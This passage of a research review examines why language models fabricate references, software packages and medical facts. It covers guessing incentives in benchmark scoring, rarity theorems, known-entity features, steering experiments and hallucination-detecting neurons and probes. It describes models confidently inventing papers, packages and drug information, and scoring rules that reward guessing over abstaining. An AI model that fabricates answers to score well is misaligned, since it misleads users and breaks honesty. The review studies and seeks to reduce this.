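Medicine also has many questions with few possible answers, such as whether a drug is safe in pregnancy. When there is only one wrong answer, 2/E equals 2 and the singleton theorem guarantees nothing. Even at a singleton rate of 20%, the theorem needs more than ten wrong answers per question to guarantee any errors. Kalai and colleagues have another bound for multiple-choice questions, but it depends on how well a given type of model can judge answers, not directly on rarity. Their analysis also leaves out cases where the right answer depends on something the prompt does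 not mention, as it often does in medical advice.

The general bound covers errors with different causes. A model may misjudge statements because it lacks the facts, or because its design cannot capture a pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models from the 1980s, which predicted each word from the two before it. After "out of", such a model cannot tell whether the sentence began with "She lost it" or "He lost it". If both are equally common, it must choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it has seen. An unknown author list and a misread laboratory value could both raise the minimum error rate, but for different reasons. The proof does not cover errors from outdated guidelines, because it assumes that the training text is correct.

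### Scoring that rewards guessing

Post-training could remove many of these errors by teaching the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It knows 60 of the answers and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, on average it scores 70 and gives 30 false answers. A developer who keeps whichever version scores higher will keep the one that fabricates.

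Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false statements.

To fix this, they propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then beats abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). The model that guesses would now score 60 + 10 − 90 = −20, and the one that abstains would still score 60.

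The incentive to guess may be stronger in some domains than in others. SWE-bench, one of the nine benchmarks, checks whether a software patch works. A patch that relies on an invented package would fail, but so would a blank submission, so the model loses no points by guessing. None of the ten benchmarks specifically tests references, and human graders who do not look references up may prefer answers that include some. In medicine, developers have more reason to reward caution, and a few of the chatbots that Ogundoyin and colleagues tested declined to give advice.

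The case for this claim is weaker than the proof about pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best strategy under commonly used scoring rules. They do not train models under different scoring rules and compare fabrication rates, which would show how much the scoring matters.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a more basic objection. Calling an answer a guess implies that the model could have withheld it, but a language model can only generate text. Incentives would then change the style of that text, but the model would still have to generate something. A model does have to generate something, but "I don't know" is also text. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name Michael Batkin's sport only when Lindsey and colleagues ran it as an assistant, so training can evidently affect whether a model fabricates as well as how its answers sound.

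### Does rarity predict error?

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports the best controlled test of the singleton theorem. Miao and Kearns chose how often each fact appeared in the training data. Their simplest models were bigram models, which choose each word based on the one before, using counts of neighbouring word pairs. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and then had it generate 10,000 records. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. If the theorem used only the singleton rate, it would predict a rise twice as steep, but it also subtracts miscalibration, which grew at the same time.

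Miao and Kearns then repeated some of the training examples, as few as 5% of them, which made the models overconfident about those facts but reduced false statements by up to 40%. In language models trained further on short biographies, the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. Because the researchers controlled the frequencies, this is good evidence that rarity causes errors, though only for facts about films and people.

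Researchers usually cannot control, or even count, how often a real paper appears in the training text. Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, used each paper's citation count as a stand-in. Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

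Among the real papers, those with more citations had more accurate references. Niimi used software to score how similar each reference was to the true one, with 1 as a perfect match. The score rose by about 0.2 for every tenfold increase in citations, and its correlation with the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75. The lowest citation count among the nearly perfect references was about 1,200. Niimi treats this as a threshold beyond which the model reproduces references almost perfectly, but some papers far above it had less accurate references, including one with 12,218 citations that scored 0.82 and had the wrong journal, year and page numbers.

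This curve leaves out the most serious errors, because a paper that does not exist has no citations to count. It shows how accurately GPT-4.1 reproduces real papers, not how often it invents them. Invented papers also complicate a simpler comparison in the study, where highly cited references averaged 1.245 on a scale from 0 to 2 and those with few citations averaged 0.725. The 17 invented papers presumably all fell into the group with few citations. Without them, that group would average about 1.09, and the gap would be much smaller.

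Among the partly wrong references, a paper's citation count had almost no correlation (0.04) with whether the model got its year right. Niimi suggests that the model infers a likely year from the topic. The prompt may be a simpler explanation, since it asked for recent papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. Niimi shows four faulty references beside the true ones, and all four are dated 2023.

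Models can also confuse famous papers. One paper has 19,612 citations, yet GPT-4.1 credited its authors with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", a title that seems to combine their work with similar papers. The model had probably seen a lot about all of these papers. Claude's false claim about Karpathy also linked a well-known person with a well-known paper, so rarity alone doesn't seem to explain either error.

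Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, compared familiar and less familiar mental health topics. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for two literature reviews on each of three disorders, one general and one about digital treatments, each with at least 20 references. Depression is the most widely studied of the three, followed by binge eating disorder and then body dysmorphic disorder, in which people become preoccupied with perceived flaws in their appearance. Digital treatments have been tested in over 100 trials for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder.

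| Disorder | Invented, general review | Invented, digital treatments | Invented, both reviews | Real references with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Binge eating | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |
| Body dysmorphic | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

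When Linardon and colleagues combined the two reviews of each disorder, the share of invented references was about equally high for binge eating and body dysmorphic disorder, and much lower for depression. In the general reviews alone, the share rose steadily from depression to binge eating to body dysmorphic disorder. In the reviews of digital treatments, it was highest for binge eating. The share of real references without errors dropped sharply only for body dysmorphic disorder. Each prompt produced just one review, so chance could account for much of the difference between these patterns. The review of digital treatments for body dysmorphic disorder was the only one with fewer than 20 references, and GPT-4o may have invented less there partly because it cited less. Still, in this study GPT-4o invented references more often for the two less studied disorders than for depression.

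A model could invent references about a rare disease and still describe the disease correctly, so these results are weak evidence about clinical claims themselves. Jung and Gonen found that models that answer questions about rare terms also tend to answer questions about invented ones. This finding is more relevant because their items included medical terms, but it concerns when models abstain and doesn't show how often their answers about rare drugs are false. Niimi expects drug data to follow the same pattern as references, but did not test this. For code, researchers can compare error rates on common and rarely used programming interfaces.

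The curves do not yet show whether rarity has the same effect in every domain. Miao and Kearns measured errors against the share of once-seen facts in a whole dataset, Niimi measured accuracy against the fame of individual papers, and Linardon and colleagues compared three topics. All three studies found more errors where information is scarcer, but the difference between a straight line in one study and a jump in another could come from what the researchers measured. The minimum error rate for calibrated base models also does not strictly apply to GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, because both have gone through post-training.

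### Causes and computations

Even if the curves matched, they would not show how a model produces its errors. Miao and Kearns found that false statements became more common as the share of facts seen only once rose, both in a modern language model and in a bigram model, which is only a table of word counts with no layers, neurons or features. The theorem would hold whether or not a model used the same neurons in every domain.

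## Does one internal check decide whether a model answers?

Code, citations and medical advice might share one mechanism for fabrication, and the best-described candidate is a check on whether the model recognises the name in a question. The model answers if the check classifies the name as familiar and declines otherwise. Fabrication in all three areas would then result from a fault in this check.

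### Features for known and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of such a check in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The researchers had the model complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, such as who directed "12 Angry Men". They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

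To find features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network with thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. At the last token of each name, they gave every feature a score:

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it.

A feature that is active on 80% of known players and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7. For features that respond to unknown names, the known rate is subtracted from the unknown rate. To find features that work for any kind of name, Ferrando and colleagues ranked each feature by its worst score across the four types. The best ones were in the middle layers. "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine" activate the top known-entity feature, while "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" activate the top unknown-entity feature.

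They then tested whether the features affect behaviour by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction, d, to the model's internal state, x:

new x = x + αd.

Boosting the unknown-entity feature made the assistant version of Gemma decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Boosting the known-entity feature made it invent facts about "Wilson Brown", a nonexistent player it had previously declined to answer a question about, but reduced refusals only slightly across all the questions. Boosting these features had weaker effects in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

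Part of the effect seems to come through attention. Some attention heads in later layers copy facts from the name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. Boosting the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less to the name, so the model had less information to use in its answer.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, and the same features changed the assistant's behavior. Post-training may therefore have connected an existing familiarity signal to declining to answer. A signal that covers both songs and cities might also cover drugs and software packages, but the experiment included neither.

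### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced more of its steps. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, features related to sport push the model towards naming one. Meanwhile, features that respond to the conversation format activate "can't answer" features, which seem to be on by default in any conversation and push the model towards an apology. The unfamiliar name strengthens the "can't answer" features through "unknown name" features, which seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. The push towards an apology is stronger, so the model declines.

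The name "Michael Jordan" activates features specific to him, which activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features. The general features suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features. When they switched on the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Switching on the "unknown name" features in the question about Jordan did not make the model decline, although the account suggests this should make declining more likely.

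### The paper that Karpathy did not write

The same study applies this account to a fabrication that arose without any intervention. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Karpathy was not an author of that paper, but the guess was plausible because he is known for work on deep learning and the paper is famous in that field. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model said it could not confidently name a paper.

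For Batson, the "can't answer" features were active and the "known answer" features were not. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, the model invented a paper for him too, and the effect grew with the strength of the intervention. For Karpathy, several of the known-entity and known-answer features were already active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features substantially, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined.

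Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls this kind of error a "misfire" and says it can happen when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That does not quite fit the Karpathy example, because the model evidently connected him with deep learning and seems to have lacked only the fact it was asked for. A check on whether a name is familiar cannot show whether the model knows a particular fact about that person.

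*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2026 paper, found that famous names did not attract more errors in questions that ask a model to choose between two scientists, though one might expect them to if familiarity causes misfires. It measured fame by the length, page views and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia article. In every model setting, errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. In one setting of a GPT model, for example, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. These results show that fame alone is a poor predictor of error, but they do not contradict the account of Karpathy, because the questions test which name a model picks, not whether it should decline.

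Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps in a replacement model, a more readable approximation of Claude, before testing them in Claude itself. They report that this method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also needed unnaturally strong interventions, and they take this as a sign that these features are only part of the mechanism.

### Features at their natural strength

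Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined the problem of strong interventions using the two features that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B. They first repeated the steering, which raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown names from 33% to 79%. But the steering vector is about twice as large as the model's whole internal state at that point, so adding it takes the feature far outside its normal range.

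They then set the unknown-entity feature to a high but still normal value at the last token of the name. Abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Raising the feature at that token to the level it reaches under steering added 12 points. The original steering, which also changed the tokens after the name, added 46 points, so the number of tokens edited probably matters as well as the strength of the edit.

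Che and Li also paired questions about known and unknown names. Gemma declined to answer 28 percentage points more often for unknown names, and Llama 3.1 8B 45 points more often. The researchers copied a feature's value from the unknown name's question into the known name's and measured how much of this gap appeared. Then they copied the value from the known name's question into the unknown one's and measured how much of the gap disappeared. They did the same with a "familiarity direction", the average difference in the model's activity between known and unknown names, which draws on many features at once.

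| What Che and Li copied | Share of the gap that appeared | Share of the gap that disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 5% | 20% |
| Familiarity direction, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| Familiarity direction, Llama | 89% | 7% |

None of the four results for single features differs reliably from zero. In Llama, adding the direction is almost enough to make the model decline as it would for an unknown name, but removing it for an unknown name changes little, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, removing the direction has more effect than adding it. Familiarity therefore seems to affect whether these models answer, but the signal is spread across many features, and the two models use it differently. Nobody has run these tests on Claude.

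A model's internal activations can also distinguish invented names from real ones without stopping it from answering. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and about real ones. From the fifth layer on, a probe separated the two perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, yet the model fabricated answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. One feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by up to fifty times did not make the model decline more often. The perfect detection is less impressive because names like "Norlandia" look invented. But the model fabricated answers even though its activations separated the invented names from the real ones, so a better detector alone would not have stopped the fabrication.

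### Answering by default

In Anthropic's account, a model declines to answer by default. Gemma behaves more as if answering were the default, since without steering it declined only a third of Che and Li's questions about unknown names. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, an even smaller model, also usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't answer correctly. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave it 784 questions, 153 of them about obscure facts that were probably in its training data, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. It got about two thirds of these wrong and declined none.

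All 147 of Qwen's refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions mentioned a year. Kazei concludes that the model declines because of the date, not because it detects that it lacks the answer. A check like this would do little against invented packages or drugs, since questions about them need not contain a date.

Kazei also found that declining does not depend on a single direction in Qwen. Pushing the model's activity along any of three directions, 50 to 81 degrees apart, made most wrong answers begin like refusals. Only about a third of the replies went on to decline, and the rest went back to answering. Kazei looked for a single feature that marks fabrication and found none. On this view, fabrication is what the normal answering process produces when a fact is missing.

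Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, reach a similar view from ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Just before a model writes its first token, it has a raw score for every token it could write. They compare the best token for starting an answer with the best token for starting a refusal:

margin = score of the best answering token − score of the best declining token.

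A margin of zero or more means that the model leans towards answering, and the margin's sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer, so the researchers could trace it to specific parts. Parts that favour answering act in earlier layers, while parts that favour declining act later and are often too weak to bring the margin below zero. On average, 27% of the unanswerable questions still had a margin of zero or more.

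Some of these questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. None was unanswerable because of an unfamiliar name, so the difference from Claude could come from the questions as well as from the models. In Claude too, a push towards naming a sport competes with a push towards declining. The two accounts differ on which push is stronger by default, and post-training may well determine this separately for each model.

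### Packages, papers and drugs

No published study appears to have tested known-entity features on the names of packages or drugs. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) calls a package error "induced" when the user asks for code that uses a nonexistent package, and "natural" when the model comes up with the name itself. In induced cases, a check could work as it does for Michael Batkin, because the unfamiliar name is in the question. In natural cases such as "huggingface-cli", there is no package name to check when the model starts to answer, because the name is complete only once the model has written it in the answer.

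The request usually concerns something familiar. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Llama-3.1-8B for Python packages that work with the tools of ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre. The model lists real packages, including "cffi" and "iris", alongside "ecmwfr" and "pyeawr", which do not exist in Python. A check on whether the topic is familiar would let the model answer, much as it did for Karpathy, but would not separate the packages that exist in Python from those that don't. Even a check on each name might pass "ecmwfr", because there is a package of that name for another programming language, R.

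The question about Karpathy contained a name, but a user who asks for ten papers on a topic gives the model no author or title to recognise. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected references on 50 computer-science topics from nine models. They then trained probes on one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, each to detect errors in one part of a reference. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 on the part it was trained for, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others, where 0.5 is chance. The signal for a wrong author list is therefore almost no help in detecting a wrong year. This is hard to reconcile with a single check that covers a whole reference, although each probe was also trained on a different kind of text, which could explain some of the drop.

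Drug names are closer to the original experiments because they often appear in the question. Mo and colleagues' study of made-up names such as "dimicillin" suggests how a familiarity check might fail on drug names. When they patched activity from these names into nonsense names, the effect was strongest at the last token of the name, roughly between layers 2 and 10, and then at the end of the prompt in later layers. Ferrando and colleagues also found their features at the last token of a name, but this is weak evidence of a shared check because models do much of their processing of any name there.

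The ending "-cillin" may make the whole name seem familiar, activating known-entity features and suppressing the tendency to decline. Alternatively, the model may register the name as unfamiliar but answer anyway because the ending influences it so strongly. Mo and colleagues did not measure known-entity features, so their results fit both explanations. They found that 55 of 70 answers that treated a made-up drug as real contained information about real drugs. Further training can also make a model more likely to accept made-up names. Meditron3-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B adapted for medicine, often accepted even names with a meaningless ending as real drugs.

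Researchers could separate these possibilities by finding the familiarity features and direction using only people, films and places, then measuring them on common, rare and invented packages, papers and drugs. Much of the material already exists. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* provides 500 invented drug names, screened with Google searches to remove any that matched a real drug or came within a letter or two of one. The package studies provide thousands of invented package names. With a model such as OLMo, whose training text is public, researchers could also count how often each real name occurs in that text.

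The crucial step would be to copy normal values between matched questions, as Che and Li did. The case for a common check would be strong if copying the signal from a well-known player made the model describe an invented drug and explain what an invented package does, if the reverse swap made it decline questions about real drugs and packages, and if random directions of equal size had neither effect. If the signal worked for people but not for packages, the check would be narrower than it looks. For packages that the model names itself, researchers would also need to record the signal while the model writes, to see whether an invented name registers as unfamiliar before it is complete.

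### A diagnosis with no unfamiliar names

Even a check that worked for every name would not apply to much of medicine. In another case study, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. Asked which one other symptom to check for, the model answered "visual disturbances". This is a good choice because the case suggests preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that can affect sight.

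The word "preeclampsia" was not in the prompt, but features for the condition were active inside the model. Features for pregnancy contributed most to them, followed by those for blood pressure. The preeclampsia features activated features for other signs of the condition, including visual problems and protein in the urine. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a competing explanation, were also active. The correct answer depended on the unstated diagnosis of preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits the competing diagnosis.

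An error in such a chain can occur without anything unfamiliar in the case. If the model gave too much weight to the pregnancy of a patient who had gallstones, it could produce the wrong question even though every term and both conditions were familiar to it. Known-entity features might not catch that mistake, because they respond to whether the model recognises something, not whether a conclusion follows from the symptoms.

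This error is hypothetical, because Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook case and the model got it right. Their study shows one way a model can reach a correct clinical answer, but not how it reaches a false one. The steps were less clear in another of their examples, a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain, partly through features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The listed symptoms contributed only weakly to those features, and the researchers could not tell whether the model had weighed that diagnosis against heart failure.

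## Do the same neurons signal errors in different domains?

Researchers can also look for neurons that are more active when a model gives false answers. If a few neurons found with trivia questions were also more active when the model invented software packages, invented references or made false claims about drugs, the three kinds of fabrication would probably share part of their computation.

### How researchers find H-neurons

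Gao and colleagues started with TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. They had each model answer every question ten times, then kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. This removed questions the model sometimes got right by luck. OpenAI's GPT-4o then marked the words that carried the answer, such as a person's name, to separate them from filler such as "The answer is".

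Next, the researchers measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer. A neuron's activation alone does not show this, because the layer multiplies the activation by a fixed list of output weights before passing it on. A very active neuron with tiny output weights has almost no effect. They therefore used a score called CETT:

CETT = |a| × ‖v‖ / ‖h‖.

Here a is the neuron's activation, v is its list of output weights, and h is the combined output of all the feed-forward neurons in the layer. The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and output weights of length 0.5, and the layer's output has length 50, the neuron's CETT is 2 × 0.5 / 50, or 0.02.

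Gao and colleagues averaged each neuron's CETT over the answer words and, separately, over the other words. They then trained a probe to tell the answer words of false answers from everything else, including the answer words of true answers and all the filler. A neuron that is active whenever the model states a fact, or whenever it writes a grammatical sentence, is no use for this task. To keep the number of neurons small, the training minimised

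prediction error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

where w₁ to wₙ are the probe's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron keeps a weight only if it improves the predictions by more than it adds to the penalty. This left Llama-3.1-8B with about nine H-neurons, the neurons with positive weights, out of 459,000. Mistral-7B, which has just as many neurons, had about 160.

### From trivia to biomedical questions

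Gao and colleagues trained these detectors on trivia in six open models and tested them on BioASQ, a set of biomedical research questions. Half the answers in the test were false. The detectors classified 66.0% to 75.5% of them correctly, depending on the model, compared with 70.1% to 83.6% on trivia. Detectors that used the same number of random neurons scored 52.8% to 66.9% on the biomedical questions. The H-neurons therefore provided some information about errors in a new subject, but even the best detector misjudged about a quarter of the answers. The BioASQ questions also cover facts from the research literature, not advice about patients.

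The researchers also asked the models questions about invented things, such as who makes a medicine called "volor pri octacap". Detector accuracy ranged from 43.1% in Llama-3.1-8B to 96.7% in Llama-3.3-70B. No answer to such a question can be true, so a high score does not show that a detector can separate true claims about drugs from false ones. In Mistral-7B, random neurons reached 80.9%, compared with 91.1% for the H-neurons.

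*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* tests transfer between trivia and biomedical questions in both directions in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. A detector trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.868 on the biomedical questions, higher than its 0.811 on trivia. A detector trained on the biomedical questions had an AUROC of 0.969 on them but only 0.626 on trivia. At its original cut-off, this detector's accuracy on trivia, averaged over true and false answers, was 50.2%, no better than guessing. Whether the signal seems shared therefore depends on which subject the detector was trained on.

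These scores may partly reflect refusals rather than false answers. The study counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a question that the model declined ten times would go into the "hallucinated" group. A detector could then do well by recognising refusals.

In the same study, separate fits selected ten neurons for trivia questions and eight for biomedical ones, with four in common. Two random lists of these lengths, drawn from the model's 348,160 neurons, would almost never share even one. A third fit, on questions people had typed into Google, selected four neurons, of which one was also on the trivia list and none was on the biomedical list. A detector trained on the Google questions still scored 0.809 on the biomedical ones, so a signal can transfer between subjects even when the method selects different neurons for each.

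The lists also change when the fit is repeated on resampled versions of the same data. Measured as the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons across both lists, the average overlap between fits was only 0.47 for trivia and 0.69 for biomedicine. The overlap between the trivia and biomedicine lists was lower still, at 4/14, or 0.29, but a list from a single fit is a poor guide to which neurons matter. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the method had left out.

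### Six subjects and six kinds of task

Vaddi and Vaddi found much weaker transfer when they compared more varied subjects. They asked five models 1,000 questions from each of six subjects and trained a detector on each subject.

| Subject | What the model had to do | AUROC in the same subject | Average AUROC in the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer trivia questions in its own words | 0.861 | 0.589 |
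| Law | Choose the right court holding from five | 0.796 | 0.570 |
| Finance | Label a sentence from financial news as positive, negative or neutral | 0.811 | 0.555 |
| Science | Answer school questions with four options | 0.802 | 0.584 |
| Morality | Judge whether an action is acceptable | 0.846 | 0.575 |
| Code | Judge whether a piece of code has a security flaw | 0.585 | 0.507 |

The average score was 0.783 within a subject and 0.563 across subjects. All five models scored lower across subjects, with drops ranging from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal signature in the neurons and that each domain needs its own detector.

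Law and science were a partial exception. Detectors trained on one scored about 0.7 on the other, and in Mistral-7B they scored 0.873 and 0.845, almost as high as on their own subject. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both subjects involve structured reasoning, but it could also be because both tasks are multiple-choice.

Some detectors did worse than chance. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, a small Nvidia model, the detector trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually scored right answers higher than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi read this as a sign that the error signals in the two domains conflict. But the same detector had an AUROC of only 0.563 on code, so it had barely found a signal for code errors.

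The study has little bearing on fabrication in code, citations and medicine. Its code task does not involve invented packages or functions, and none of its tasks cover citations or medicine. Only the trivia questions require the model to produce a fact, since every other task has it choose from a fixed set of answers. For example, a model that labels a gloomy sentence about a company's profits as positive has made an error but has not invented anything.

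The selected neurons also changed when the subject stayed the same. Asking Nemotron to think step by step before answering trivia questions cut the number of selected neurons from 131 to 55. Across all experiments, fits that differed only in their random starting point had an average overlap of 0.467. A different list of neurons for each subject is therefore unsurprising in itself, so the drop in AUROC is better evidence.

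### Errors within medicine

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the signal in medical answers. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and three models adapted for medicine: BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and PMC-LLaMA-7B. Each model answered about 21,000 questions from four sets. MedMCQA and MedQA contain exam questions. The other two sets come from PubMedQA and contain questions about the findings of research papers. Experts labeled one of them and a program labeled the other.

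Vankadaru and colleagues trained a probe on the neurons of one layer, at about the point where the answer begins. In each model's best layer, the probe's AUROC was between 0.767 and 0.863. A probe trained on 500 random neurons from the same layer scored almost the same, 0.763 to 0.859. Carefully chosen neurons had a clear advantage only in sets of fewer than about 50, and the advantage had disappeared by about 300. The researchers conclude that the signal is spread over many neurons that carry similar information, which does not fit the idea of a few special H-neurons.

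A simpler explanation for some of these scores is that the probes detected which set a question came from. The researchers combined the four sets, and the models made far more errors in some sets than in others. Meditron-7B got 74% of the MedQA questions wrong but only 5% of those in the larger PubMedQA set. A detector that used only the source set would therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.77 for this model, and the probe reached 0.796. For PMC-LLaMA-7B, the two figures are about 0.76 and 0.767. Almost any 500 neurons can probably be used to distinguish exam questions from questions about research papers, so this could also explain why random neurons did so well.

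The scores within a single set don't have this problem. The probes scored below 0.62 on both sets of exam questions for Meditron-7B and PMC-LLaMA-7B, so they detected little signal in those models. For Llama-3.1-8B, they scored 0.859 on MedMCQA and 0.785 on MedQA, which is good evidence of a real signal.

That signal did not extend to all of medicine. A probe trained on Llama's MedMCQA answers scored 0.762 on the other exam, MedQA, but 0.630 on the PubMedQA questions labelled by experts. A probe trained on those PubMedQA questions scored 0.903 on the rest of PubMedQA but only 0.555 and 0.543 on the two exams. All of these questions were medical, so a probe can fail to transfer even within one domain.

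### Errors within one reference

Chen and colleagues made a narrower comparison, between the parts of a single reference. They checked all 108,000 references from their nine models against OpenAlex, a large index of scholarly works, and had a model with web search recheck the doubtful cases. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 references and agreed with the result for 93% of them.

When Chen and colleagues asked for 15 references at a time, the models got the authors right in 3% to 13% of references, the title in 11% to 40%, the year in 22% to 41%, the journal or conference in 13% to 39%, and the DOI (a permanent identifier that links to the paper) in 6% to 54%. No model got every part right in more than 8% of its references.

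The formatting style had almost no effect on the error rate, but position in the list mattered. The first two references were the most accurate, and the error rate was higher and roughly constant from the third onwards. The models seem to start with the papers they have memorized best.

Qwen2.5-32B, the best of the nine models, got 53.5% of the DOIs right but only 40.2% of the titles, which looks odd because a title should be easier to remember than a string of digits. The checking program looked references up by DOI first, so it may have accepted real DOIs that belonged to different papers. The DOI figures are therefore probably less reliable than the others.

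To train the probes, Chen and colleagues fed finished references back into Qwen2.5-32B with a label around each part, and recorded the model's activity at the title, the authors and so on. They used different topics for training and testing, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising the topic. Each probe detected errors well in its own part of the reference but performed close to chance on the others.

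By this test, even errors in a reference's author list and its title are separate. If failed transfer proved separate mechanisms, which is doubtful, a single reference would need about five mechanisms, and comparing citations with code and medicine would hardly matter.

The separation also depends on the model. When the researchers repeated the test with Mistral-Small-24B, the probes transferred noticeably better from one part to another. Some of what the probes detected may also be surface features of the text. The probe for years worked best at the second of 64 layers, where the model has done very little processing. It may have picked up which years are often wrong, which wouldn't help in judging a title.

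### Invented packages and functions

No published study appears to have trained a probe on invented packages or functions. The closest studies predict other faults in code. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests, using the model's activity after it has read the programming task but before it has written anything. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a prediction based only on prompt length.

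This is far above the 0.585 that Vaddi and Vaddi found for security flaws, so errors in code are not always hard to detect from a model's activity. But code can fail its tests for many reasons besides an invented package. A signal that exists before the model writes any code may mostly reflect the task's difficulty.

In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied errors that more closely resemble invented functions. They used the internal activity of agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, to detect wrong tool choices and badly formed inputs with up to 86.4% accuracy. A badly formed input is similar to passing the nonexistent "descending" option to Python's sorted function. However, an agent usually has a description of its tools in the prompt, while a model writing ordinary code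 often has to rely on its training for which options exist.

In *CoHalLo*, Jia, Sang and colleagues (2025) tried to find the line of a program that contains a hallucination. Their method ranked a faulty line first in 42.5% of cases and among the top ten in 83.3%. But they probed separate models, such as CodeBERT, which they trained to detect hallucinations in finished code. The results show that faulty code has recognisable features, but they do not show what happened inside the model that wrote it.

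The closest work on packages is the model editing by Liu and colleagues. To choose which parts of a model to edit, they compared its scores for the first tokens of invented and real package names at the point where a list of packages begins. They then calculated how much each block of weights affected the difference and edited the five blocks with the largest effect. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 such blocks, seven in each layer.

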